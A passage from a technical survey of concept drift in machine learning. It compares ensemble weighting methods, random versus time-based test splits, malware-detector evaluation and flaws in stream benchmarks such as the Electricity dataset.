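If a rule has 20 adjustable numbers, each with ten possible values, a pool containing every version of it has 10²⁰ members. The bound is still only 160 mistakes, but no computer could collect 10²⁰ votes for every prediction. When a pool covers all the plausible rules, choosing the weights amounts to learning a new rule from the new labels. The argument against reweighting therefore applies to small collections of trained classifiers, which is what companies usually have.

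A pool of simple members can also work well for one concept and poorly for the next. Kolter and Maloof tested Avrim Blum's 1997 version of Weighted Majority, in which each of 27 members covers one pair of feature values, such as "small" and "red", and predicts the label that last appeared with that pair. It did better than their own method on "small and red", slightly worse on "green or circular", and considerably worse on "medium or large". They attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of representing definitions that contain "or" with weighted pairs of features.

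The weights can also depend on the input. In *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, Elwell and Polikar (2011) mention a method by Tsymbal and others that gives a member more weight if its training data came from the same region as the current case. Input-dependent weights can produce rules that fixed weights cannot. Suppose one member answers "yes" above 0.2 and another above 0.9, and the true boundary is at 0.7. Following the second member up to 0.7 and the first above it always gives the right answer, whereas a rule based only on the votes errs on at least 20% of inputs.

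In this example, the boundary at 0.7 is now part of the weighting rule, which someone has to learn from new labels, so the rule is itself a new classifier. It can be right on an input only if at least one member is right, so its minimum error is the probability that all the members are wrong at once. In the original threshold example, all three are wrong between 0.4 and 0.7, so the minimum is still 30%.

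### Ensembles that add members

The most direct solution is to train new members as the data change. Wang, Fan and colleagues, in *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers*, divide the stream into equal chunks and train one member on each. Their Accuracy-Weighted Ensemble then tests all the members on the newest chunk and gives member i the weight

w_i = MSE_r − MSE_i.

MSE_i is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability that member i gave to the true class. MSE_r is the same average for random guessing at the known class frequencies. With two equally common classes, MSE_r is 0.25, so a member with an error of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The method drops any member that does no better than chance and keeps only a fixed number of the best members.

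Kolter and Maloof's Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM) starts with a single member and adds a new one whenever the ensemble makes a mistake. Every member keeps learning from each example. DWM halves a member's weight after each wrong prediction, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and removes members whose weight falls below a threshold (0.01 in the paper's experiments). On large or noisy streams, it makes these changes only at intervals, such as every 50 examples.

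Elwell and Polikar's Learn++.NSE trains one member on each new batch and never discards any it has accepted. It measures every member's error on the newest batch, with more emphasis on cases the existing ensemble got wrong. It caps this error ε at ½, computes ε/(1 − ε), and averages the result over time, with the most emphasis on recent batches. The member's weight is the logarithm of the average's reciprocal. A member whose error has stayed at 20% gets a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and one whose error has stayed at 50% gets zero. If an old concept returns, members trained on it can regain their weight.

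All three methods did better than a single classifier in most of the tests in their papers. To learn why, we have to separate the benefit of adding new classifiers from the benefits of combining several classifiers and weighting them well.

### Where the gains come from

Wang and colleagues used an artificial stream with a gradually moving flat boundary and compared an ensemble of eight members with two single classifiers. One learned from the newest chunk only, and the other from all eight chunks. With 1,000 examples per chunk, the error rates were:

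| Learner | Single, newest chunk | Single, eight chunks | Ensemble of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 16.00% | 14.68% | 10.54% |
| Naive Bayes | 7.02% | 10.53% | 7.35% |

The ensemble of trees had about a third less error than a single tree trained on the newest chunk. A tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with steps, and averaging several trees smooths the steps, which would help even without drift. With naive Bayes, the single classifier was slightly better than the ensemble, which suggests that recent data mattered more than the weights. The comparison did not include an ensemble with equal votes, so it cannot show how much the weights contributed.

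The ensemble also did better than single classifiers on real card payments. Wang and colleagues measured the money recovered from frauds, minus $90 per investigation. With 12,000 payments per chunk, the eight-member ensemble gained about $289,000, compared with $203,000 for a single classifier trained on the newest chunk and $216,000 for one trained on all eight chunks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a suitably weighted ensemble outperforms a single classifier trained on the same chunks, but the proof assumes that the members' errors are independent random variations with no shared bias. After real drift, old members tend to make the same mistakes, as the three thresholds do, and averaging does not cancel them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on fewer, more recent chunks may still do better than the ensemble.

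In an example from Kolter and Maloof, an ensemble has 20 members, each trained on 500 examples, when the concept switches to one on which all of them are wrong. The Streaming Ensemble Algorithm gives its members equal votes, so it has to replace at least half of them, which takes 5,000 examples. DWM also adds one member per 500 examples, but it halves the old members' weights each time. After three rounds, the old members' combined weight is 20 × 0.125 = 2.5, so the three new members outvote them after only 1,500 examples. The new members learn the new concept, and the reweighting lets them outvote the old ones sooner. If no new members arrived and the old ones did not keep learning, neither ensemble would recover.

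None of the three papers tests an ensemble that stops training at some point and afterwards only changes its weights, but the best possible accuracy of such an ensemble can be calculated for the artificial SEA stream. Each case has two relevant features, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and its class depends on whether their sum is at most b. Kolter and Maloof set b to 8, 9, 7 and 9.5 in turn. Members that had learned only the first rule perfectly would all be wrong in the last period whenever the sum was between 8 and 9.5. This happens in (9.5² − 8²)/200 = 13.1% of cases, and changing the weights could not reduce that error. DWM's error just before the end of each of the last three periods was only 2% to 4%.

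A fixed ensemble with one perfect member for each of the first three rules would do much better. Its member for b = 9 would misclassify (9.5² − 9²)/200 = 4.6% of cases in the last period. The error from a missing rule therefore depends on how close the nearest stored rule is to it.

On the New South Wales electricity data, DWM was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a single naive Bayes classifier. The weights may explain little of this gain, since Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl gained ten points on electricity data by resetting naive Bayes at fixed intervals. On a task of predicting a professor's preferences for meetings, DWM averaged 55%, compared with 52% for naive Bayes and 57% for Blum's Weighted Majority. Kolter and Maloof again attribute Blum's advantage to the ensemble's members, which used pairs of features that suited the task better.

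Elwell and Polikar provide the best evidence on the weights, because they compared several voting methods using the same type of member. All the methods trained a new member on every batch. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over time for decision trees and support vector machines (SVMs). The checkerboard figures are also averaged over four patterns of rotation speed.

| Stream and members | Newest member only | Equal votes | Weights from latest error | Learn++.NSE |
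| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving clusters, trees | 77.7 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Moving clusters, SVMs | 74.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Rotating checkerboard, trees | 68.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| Rotating checkerboard, SVMs | 77.9 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| SEA, trees | 86.7 | 95.6 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| SEA, SVMs | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Nebraska weather, trees | 66.8 | 72.8 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
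| Nebraska weather, SVMs | 67.8 | 77.8 | 70.2 | 78.8 |

Equal votes beat the newest member alone in seven of the eight rows, often by a wide margin. The batches were small, only 30 days each for the weather data, so a single member had little data to train on. On the weather data, the newest member did slightly worse than always forecasting "no rain", which would have been right 69% of the time.

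Outside the checkerboard stream, Learn++.NSE was at most three points better than equal votes, and in one row it was slightly worse. Weights based only on the latest batch did worse than equal votes in five of the eight rows, probably because an error rate measured on so few examples is unreliable. Elwell and Polikar cite Gao and others, who argue for equal votes because a member's past errors are a poor predictor of its future accuracy when the distribution keeps changing.

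The largest gains over equal votes, six to eight points, were on the checkerboard stream, where the pattern of classes returned after every half-turn. When the board turned at a constant speed, members regained a high weight 200 batches after their training, when their pattern returned. Their weights were low at 100 and 300 batches, when the classes were reversed. Part of the gain came from keeping old members rather than from reweighting them, because the equal-vote method kept only 25 members and had probably dropped most of the useful ones by the time their pattern returned.

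Elwell and Polikar also found that Learn++.NSE did better than DWM on the checkerboard and weather data, and about as well on the other two streams. The comparison may be unfair to DWM, because they removed members whose weight fell below 0.5, whereas Kolter and Maloof had used a threshold of 0.01. If each mistake halves a member's weight, the weight falls below 0.5 after the member has made two more mistakes than the best member, but below 0.01 only after it has made seven more.

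Keeping every member also takes more computing time, because Learn++.NSE tests all of them on each new batch. On the weather data, it took 117 seconds for 583 batches, compared with 12 seconds for the ensemble limited to 25 members.

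## Why closed datasets hide drift

Elwell and Polikar tested their ensembles on examples in the order they arrived. Most comparisons of classifiers instead use closed datasets, which are collected and labelled once and then reused unchanged. The usual test is a random split, in which researchers shuffle the examples, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the shuffled examples into ten parts and test on each part in turn, using a model trained on the other nine.

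### What shuffling does to the test

Randomly splitting a dataset makes the training and test examples exchangeable, which means that swapping a training example with a test example gives another split that was just as likely. Exchangeable examples all have the same probability distribution, so the two sets differ only by chance. The test score therefore measures how well a model does on new cases from the distribution it learned from. It cannot show how well the model will do after deployment if drift changes that distribution.

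This holds even if the concept changed during data collection. If one example arrived at each time from 1 to n, a randomly chosen example from either part has the distribution

P_mix(X,Y) = [P_1(X,Y) + … + P_n(X,Y)] / n.

When a dataset is split at random, the training and test sets contain the same mixture of old and new concepts. Unless the date is one of the model's inputs, the order in which the examples arrived doesn't affect the score. Scrambling all the dates would remove any sign of drift from the record but wouldn't change the scores.

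Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" above a boundary and "no" below it. The boundary is at 0.3 for the first half of the collection period and at 0.7 for the second. When the data from both halves is shuffled together, half of the inputs between 0.3 and 0.7 are labelled "yes" and half "no". A model given only the input must get half of them wrong, which is 20% of all cases. If the model is instead trained on the first half and tested on the second, it places the boundary at 0.3 and gets everything between 0.3 and 0.7 wrong, which is 40% of cases.

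| Test | Input only | Input and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 20% | near 0% |
| Train on first half, test on second | 40% | 40% |

If the model also sees the date, it can learn both rules and when to apply each, so its error on the shuffled test is close to zero. The date does not help in the other test, because the boundary never moves in the first half. Real datasets often contain features that reveal the date indirectly, such as a software version. Such features can raise the score on a random split without making the model better at predicting new cases.

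Suppose a company trains the model on all the data, with the date as an input, and deploys it. The error stays near zero if the boundary stays at 0.7, rises to 20% if the boundary moves to 0.9, and rises to 40% if it returns to 0.3. The shuffled test would have given the same near-perfect score in all three cases.

Random splits are appropriate for some purposes. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, describes two people with the same record of transactions. Alice wants to find undetected frauds among past transactions, while Bob wants to block new ones. Alice's unlabelled cases come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split is the right test for her, and testing only on later transactions would make her classifier look worse than it is. Bob needs a time split, in which every test example is later than every training example.

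### Does a small lead survive?

Researchers use closed datasets mainly to compare methods. A score that is too optimistic might still be useful for this if the best method on a shuffled test is also the best after drift.

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that a classifier's small lead on a benchmark often disappears in practice. On ten randomly selected datasets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that draws a flat boundary between classes, with the best result he could find in the literature. On the Segmentation dataset, always guessing the same class gave an error of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method therefore achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing, and on the other nine datasets it achieved between 85% and 100%. Hand argued that simple methods capture the broad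 features of a distribution and complicated ones add the fine details. He expected the details to change first, so drift could outweigh the small advantage they provide.

Hand illustrated this with unsecured two-year loans from a large British bank. He trained the linear method and a decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to every second customer up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank has to wait two years to learn how all the loans in the training set turned out, and by then it would be considering roughly its 40,000th customer. The tree's lead would therefore be disappearing just as the bank started to use the tree.

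In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) accepted most of Hand's premises, including the importance of drift, but not his conclusion. On the Segmentation dataset, the linear method made nearly six times as many errors as the best one. Friedman pointed out that if a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

Friedman also saw no reason to prefer older methods when drift is likely. Most modern methods have a setting for regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, so users can make a modern model as simple as necessary. Cross-validation will tend to select too little regularisation, because its test examples resemble the training examples more than future cases will. Friedman therefore advised using more regularisation than cross-validation selects.

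In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed but replied that analysts often don't know how much more heavily to regularise. Without that knowledge, they have no reason to expect a heavily regularised modern method to do better than an older one. He also suspected that postal codes change little, whereas credit and fraud change a lot. When the distribution is unstable, a slight shift could outweigh a tenfold reduction in error, from 0.1% to 0.01%.

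Friedman has the better argument about which methods to use. Hand's loan data show one classifier's lead over another shrinking at one bank, which is little evidence that simple methods are generally safer. But neither thought a lead on shuffled data could be trusted by itself, and later researchers have tested such leads directly by splitting the data by time.

### Evidence from time splits

In 2022, Yao, Choi and colleagues assembled five datasets covering six prediction tasks for *Wild-Time*. They trained models on the earlier years, then tested them on held-out examples from those years and on examples from later years. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under standard training, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where it shows AUROC × 100.

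| Task | Same years as training | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%. The drop in this table is smaller, 11.5 points or about 15% of the original scores, so the 20% probably also reflects the other methods they tried. They compared 13 methods, including several designed to cope with changing distributions, and none was consistently better than standard training. One of them, an ensemble method that averages a network's weights from several points in its training, did better than standard training on two tasks, worse on three and equally well on one.

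Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the 20% is not an estimate of how much performance models usually lose. Their results do show that testing on a held-out sample from the training years can hide a large drop.

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) examined whether time splits also change which methods look best. They first reviewed 100 datasets from existing benchmarks for tabular data (data in rows and columns). Of those without other faults, 53 might contain drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for a time split.

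Rubachev and colleagues then built a new benchmark from eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They tested the same methods on a time split and on a random split of the same size. The table shows the average percentage improvement over a plain neural network.

| Method | Random split | Time split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 2.02 | 0.91 |
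| Ensemble of networks with number embeddings | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| TabR | 0.60 | −2.78 |
| Network with number embeddings | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Network with longer training on altered data | −0.47 | −1.98 |

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On the time split, its lead over the plain network fell by more than half, and an ensemble of networks overtook it. TabR, which looks up similar training examples and uses their labels, fell from third place to last. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that the examples it looks up may no longer be useful after drift. But TabR's advantage on random splits came mostly from one weather dataset, so its fall may not be typical, while the change for XGBoost appeared across more datasets.

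These results support only part of Hand's case. Leads shrank or disappeared on later data, as he predicted. But across the eight time-split datasets, the simplest method, a linear model, had the worst average rank of the 18 methods tested.

### Random splits before a later test

Researchers usually set aside a third group of examples, the validation set, to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues used the latest examples before the test period as their validation set, so they trained their models only on older ones.

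Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the later test period but divided the earlier examples between training and validation at random. On the same eight datasets, this improved the performance of 11 methods by an average of 2.17%. The random split changed only the training and validation sets, so the result is compatible with the case for testing models on later data.

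The improvement seems to come mainly from fresher training data. In an experiment with three of the methods, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test sets fixed and moved the training period closer to the test period, which improved performance by 1.62%. In another, they chose a validation set further in time from the training data, like the test set. This improved performance by 0.59%, which fits Friedman's warning about choosing a model on examples too similar to its training data. A random validation set has this problem, but the benefit of fresher training data apparently outweighs it.

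Cai and Ye also designed a time split that trains on the latest examples and validates on the oldest. It improved performance by 2.18%, about as much as the random split, and its scores were more stable than the random split's. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with the original time split, compared with 154% higher for the random split. Part of that difference arises because the random split's figure combines results from three different shuffles.

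TabR gained 2.0% from the random split, and the methods' ranking moved closer to the one usually seen on shuffled data. Some of the ranking changes that Rubachev and colleagues found may therefore have come from withholding the most recent examples from training. A company that deploys a model would normally want to train on those examples if their labels had arrived.

### Drift or dataset size?

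BeyondArena has 142 tabular datasets, of which 103 use random splits. The others use time splits or grouped splits, which test a model on groups that were not in the training data, such as new hospitals. For the time-split datasets, BeyondArena creates several tests by moving the cut-off date back, always keeping at least half of the data for training.

*Beyond IID* uses the benchmark to compare 11 models, including tabular foundation models. These are large networks that have been trained on many tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. The foundation models did best on small datasets with random splits, while older methods with carefully tuned settings did best on datasets split by time.

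The foundation models' weaker results on time-split datasets may be due to dataset size rather than poor handling of drift. Of the time-split datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. When the researchers controlled for size, using a time split no longer had a significant effect on the best foundation model's rank. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a newer foundation model, reaches a similar conclusion. The model ranks first on the benchmark as a whole but behind tuned ensembles of neural networks on the time-split datasets. On time-split datasets with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best older methods.

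This is consistent with the results of Rubachev and colleagues, who held size constant by comparing two splits of the same datasets. Drift could still have done damage that *Beyond IID* did not detect, because the paper analysed ranks, which would stay the same if drift made every method worse by the same amount.

Random splits remain common in reports on new models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) presents its main BeyondArena results on the 103 datasets with random splits because its models do not represent temporal order. The Seldon model ranks second of 42 entries on these datasets and fourth on all 142.

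### Malware over time

Random splits can be far more misleading in malware detection, because malicious programs come in families of close relatives. If researchers shuffle several years of apps before splitting them, the training set will probably contain at least one member of each family, which makes its relatives in the test set easy to recognise. A deployed detector also has to recognise families that were not in its training data.

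*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed three rules for more realistic tests of malware classifiers. The training apps must all be older than the test apps. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, or a classifier could learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use a recently added Android function. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which the researchers set at 10% for Android.

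The 2019 paper TESSERACT evaluates two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores when malware makes up 10% of both the training and test sets.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

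Drift accounts for only part of the difference between the first and last rows, because the classifiers were trained on apps from all three years in cross-validation but from only one year in the realistic test. Still, a security company in early 2015 would have had no apps from 2016 to learn from, so the lower scores are closer to what it could have expected.

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline. When 90% of the apps were malicious in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 in the realistic test. A program that labelled every app as malware would have scored 0.95, so these high scores are weak evidence of resistance to drift.

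Following the rules does not guarantee a reliable result. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared two datasets that both follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent. Each contains more than 240,000 apps from 2014 to 2018, but five detectors scored consistently higher on APIGraph.

The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets define malware differently. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 antivirus programs flag it, while Transcendent requires only four, so the malware in APIGraph may be easier to recognise. The apps also come from different sources. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those in the training data, but APIGraph showed no such trend. A detector could therefore score well on APIGraph because it copes well with change or because the test data contains less change.

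The datasets also use different dates. Transcendent uses a date stored in the app's code, which attackers can easily alter. APIGraph uses the date when someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Chow and colleagues compared such submission dates with the dates apps appeared in Google's app store. For malware from 2023, the submission dates matched the store dates no better than randomly chosen later dates, even after an adjustment for delays. A time split based on submission dates may therefore put many apps in the wrong order for anyone protecting that store.

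Chow and colleagues also surveyed other Android malware datasets and found that 95% broke at least three of their recommendations. Researchers now have longer records, such as *LAMDA* (2025), which covers more than a million apps and 1,380 malware families from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. But a longer record does not solve the problem of unreliable dates.

### In defence of closed tests

Closed datasets let researchers compare methods on identical examples, even years apart. Hand accepted this advantage but warned that it weakens as researchers try more methods on the same collection, because more of them will do well on it by chance.

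Researchers can compare methods fairly on a shared time split as well as on a shared random split. A practical advantage of random splits is that researchers can reshuffle the same data many times to see how much of a result is due to chance. Random splits can also be enough for a first selection of methods. In the tests by Rubachev and colleagues, number embeddings and ensembles improved on the plain network with either split. But a random split would have made TabR wrongly appear better than the plain network on these tasks, so the final choice of a model to predict future cases needs a test on later data.

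### What a time split leaves out

A time split corrects the main fault of a shuffled test because the test examples come later than the training examples. But the score depends on where the cut falls. In the moving-boundary example, a model trained on the first quarter of the data places the boundary at 0.3. A third of the remaining data follows that rule and two thirds follows the new one, so the model's error is two thirds of 40%, or about 27%. The error rises to 40% with the cut halfway through, and stays at 40% with the cut at three quarters because most of the training data still follows the old rule.

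Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for misleading scores that come from a fortunate choice of the date separating training data from test data. A longer gap between training and testing does not always lower the score. In the yearbook test, models trained on photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on ones from 1981 to 1986.

Testing at several cut-off dates, as BeyondArena does, reduces the role of luck, but all the dates come from one past history. If the boundary had first moved a month after data collection ended, every possible split would have shown an error near zero. The history may also be a poor guide to how opponents will respond to a new detector, since malware developers in 2016 might have written different programs to evade it.

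A falling error rate on later data can also hide damage from drift, because the later cases may be easier to predict. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that this happened on their loan-default dataset, where the error rate fell even though the data were changing.

Time splits can also ignore label delay. In many, the training period runs right up to the test period, but a realistic test for Hand's two-year loans would leave two years between the last training loan and the first test loan. Cai and Ye's advice to train on the latest examples therefore helps only to the extent that labels for those examples are available.

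The largest omission is retraining, since a time split usually tests a static model and many companies update theirs. Suppose the second half of the moving-boundary data contains 10,000 cases, and a company retrains its model on the first 500 as soon as their labels arrive. If the labels arrive without delay, the error is 40% for those 500 cases and close to zero for the other 9,500, an average of about 2%. A static model's error over the same period is 40%, and a standard time split would report that figure even for the company that retrains.

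Updating does not always work so well. When Yao and colleagues updated the models at each time step and tested them on the next few steps, they again found an average drop of about 20%. An extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), similarly found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. To learn how well an updating method works, researchers need a test in which the model keeps learning, such as prequential evaluation.

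## Whether recorded and synthetic streams test adaptation

Prequential evaluation preserves the time order of examples and lets the model keep learning, so it avoids the main faults of both random splits and time splits. But a high prequential score doesn't prove that a model has adapted to drift. The best-studied example of this problem is the Electricity dataset, which researchers had used in more than 40 concept drift experiments by 2013.

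### Repeated labels in the Electricity data

The dataset contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales. The task is to predict whether the price is above its average over the last 24 hours (UP) or below it (DOWN). A price far above the day's average rarely drops below it within half an hour, so the same label tends to occur many times in a row.

Žliobaitė (2013) tested a rule that ignores the inputs and predicts that the last label will repeat, in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*. DOWN makes up 58% of the benchmark's labels. If the labels were independent, two in a row would match 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²), but the rule was right 85% of the time. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) report in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* that a DOWN follows a DOWN 87% of the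 time and an UP follows an UP 83% of the time, which accounts for the rule's accuracy (0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.85).

They call this rule the No-Change classifier. Only six of 16 published results for new stream classifiers on this dataset were better. The 80.8% accuracy that Kolter and Maloof reported for Dynamic Weighted Majority was not among them.

Žliobaitė also considered a drift detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the classifier forgets everything and predicts whichever label has been more common since. Its accuracy is 58% with no alarms, when it always predicts DOWN, and 85% with an alarm after every example, when it repeats the last label. Between these extremes, accuracy generally rises with the number of alarms, even though the alarms are unrelated to drift. If the labels were independent, constant alarms would have lowered accuracy from 58% to 51%.

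### A corrected measure

Frequent forgetting can improve accuracy even in a stream without drift. Suppose two classes are equally common, the inputs are pure noise, and each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. These probabilities never change, so there is no concept drift. A classifier that learns from the whole history can do no better than about 50%. One that predicts the majority among the last three labels is right 82.8% of the time, and one that repeats the last label is right 90% of the time. Accuracy rises as the memory gets shorter, which is easy to mistake for successful adaptation. In a recorded stream, this effect is hard to distinguish from adaptation to drift, because a run of equal labels can also come from a brief change in class frequencies.

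Cohen's kappa does not correct for this, because it compares a classifier's accuracy p₀ only with the accuracy p_c expected by chance:

κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c).

For the three-label rule, κ is (0.828 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.66, which looks respectable. Bifet and colleagues propose a second measure, Kappa Plus, which replaces p_c with the accuracy of the No-Change classifier, p_nc:

κ⁺ = (p₀ − p_nc) / (1 − p_nc).

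The three-label rule now scores (0.828 − 0.9)/0.1 = −0.72. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that is only as accurate as No-Change scores 0. On the Electricity data, Dynamic Weighted Majority's 80.8% accuracy gives a score of about −0.31.

Always predicting the more common class can be a harder baseline to beat than No-Change. With two classes, the baselines make different predictions only after a label of the rarer class, so No-Change does better only if that label repeats more than half the time. In the Ozone dataset, 3% of the labels are high-ozone days, and 11% of those are followed by another. No-Change is right 94% of the time on this dataset, while always predicting a normal day is right 97% of the time. Bifet and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kappas.

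Souza and colleagues consider Kappa Plus a way to compensate for a fault in the datasets without fixing it. They also point out that it doesn't suit methods that work without true labels, because No-Change needs the latest true label for every prediction.

### Naive strategies on six datasets

Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, tested four strategies on six recorded datasets. One was No-Change. The other three used Hoeffding trees: a static tree trained on the first 10% of the stream, a tree that kept learning but never restarted, and a tree that restarted at random. They used the restart probability that worked best on each dataset, so the random-restart strategy had some benefit of hindsight.

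They compared these with a tree that restarted after DDM alarms and with Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of 30 trees that replaces its worst member when ADWIN raises an alarm. They also ran the ensemble with random alarms instead of ADWIN's. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Dataset | No-Change | Static tree | Learning tree | Random restarts | Tree with DDM | Ensemble with ADWIN | Ensemble with random alarms |
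| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 85.3 | 43.5 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Forest cover | 95.1 | 53.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Nebraska weather | 68.0 | 68.5 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| Airline delays | 58.1 | 61.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Poker hands | 74.5 | 45.0 | 76.1 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 79.6 |
| Parking spaces | – | 73.7 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |

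Almeida and colleagues concluded that the electricity, forest cover and Nebraska weather streams may be trivial tests of drift handling. On forest cover, No-Change beat every other method. On the other two, the ensemble did slightly better with random alarms than with ADWIN's, so its lead over the single trees probably came from having many trees. The same reasoning would rule out the airline data. There, random alarms again did better than ADWIN's, and a single tree that never restarted beat both ensembles.

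A stream described as "trivial" can still change. The static tree was only 43.5% accurate on Electricity, worse than always predicting DOWN. But a tree that simply kept learning recovered most of the lost accuracy, which Almeida and colleagues take as a sign of mostly virtual drift.

ADWIN's alarms helped most on the poker hands, where they beat random alarms by eight points. Yet there is the least reason to expect drift in this dataset, because the chance of being dealt a given hand never changes. Souza and colleagues found that No-Change scores 43% on the original dataset, as expected for independent labels, but 75% on the version distributed with MOA, a popular program for stream experiments. That version has the hands in a different order, and nobody has explained why. No-Change's 74.5% in the table suggests that Almeida and colleagues used the reordered version, so ADWIN was probably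 responding to the reordering.

The parking data, images of free and occupied spaces, have no No-Change score because the models did not receive labels immediately. Each day they learned from 50 images of each class from the day before. With immediate labels, No-Change would have been right 99.96% of the time.

### Synthetic streams

Synthetic generators avoid some of these problems. In the SEA stream, for instance, the labels are independent and the researcher decides when the threshold for the sum of the two relevant inputs moves, so the researcher can count missed drifts and false alarms. The researcher also knows the kind of drift, because only the threshold changes.

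However, the rules that assign classes in synthetic streams are very simple. SEA has a straight boundary, and moving the threshold from 9 to 8 changes the correct class in only (9² − 8²)/200 = 8.5% of cases. Other popular generators rotate a flat boundary or swap features. A method can do well on such streams because its assumptions happen to match the generator's.

*OEBench* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared learning methods on six synthetic generators and 55 recorded streams. Boosted decision trees did well on the synthetic streams, but no method was consistently best on the recorded ones. The synthetic streams also had no missing values and far fewer outliers. The paper concluded that results on synthetic streams can be a misleading guide to performance on real ones.

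Most generators also lack the dependence between neighbouring examples that is common in recorded data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) uses a generator in which the inputs follow a random walk, so neighbouring points are close together and often have the same label. Each stream has eight concepts of 30,000 points, so the times of the changes are known. For a more realistic test, the paper uses air-quality measurements from Seoul, with each of the eight concepts taken from a different monitoring station. The times of the changes are again known, but differences between stations may be a poor model of change at one station.

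Even with known dates, a detector's score depends on how long after a drift an alarm still counts. If the drift comes at example 10,000 and the alarm at 10,600, the alarm is correct under a limit of 1,000 examples. Under a limit of 500, it is false and the detector has missed the drift. Iovine and colleagues combine three measures into one score:

share of drifts detected × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / limit).

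A detector that finds 80% of drifts, with 25% false alarms and an average delay of half the limit, scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30. Doubling the limit would raise this to at least 0.45 without any change in the detector's alarms.

### Streams from an insect sensor

Recorded streams have the opposite fault, because researchers rarely know when or how the data drifted. There are also few of them. Souza and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the field relied on about 15 recorded datasets. With so few, the choice of datasets can decide which drift detector appears better. Souza and colleagues paired naive Bayes with DDM and with CUSUM, a close relative of the Page–Hinkley test. DDM did better on one set of three datasets, the two performed about equally on another set, and CUSUM did better on a third set.

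To obtain real measurements with known drifts, they used a sensor for a mosquito trap. When an insect flies through a beam of infrared light, the light varies slightly with the beating of its wings. The classifier has to identify the species and sex from 33 features of this signal. Insects beat their wings at different rates in warm and cold air, so temperature is a hidden context like those Widmer and Kubat described.

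The researchers recorded about a million passages over three months, in chambers where they varied the temperature from 20 to 40 °C. They then arranged the examples by temperature to create abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drifts, and removed temperature from the inputs. Within each temperature, they sampled examples at random to exclude other sources of drift. Ten of the 11 resulting streams have six classes, the males and females of three mosquito species.

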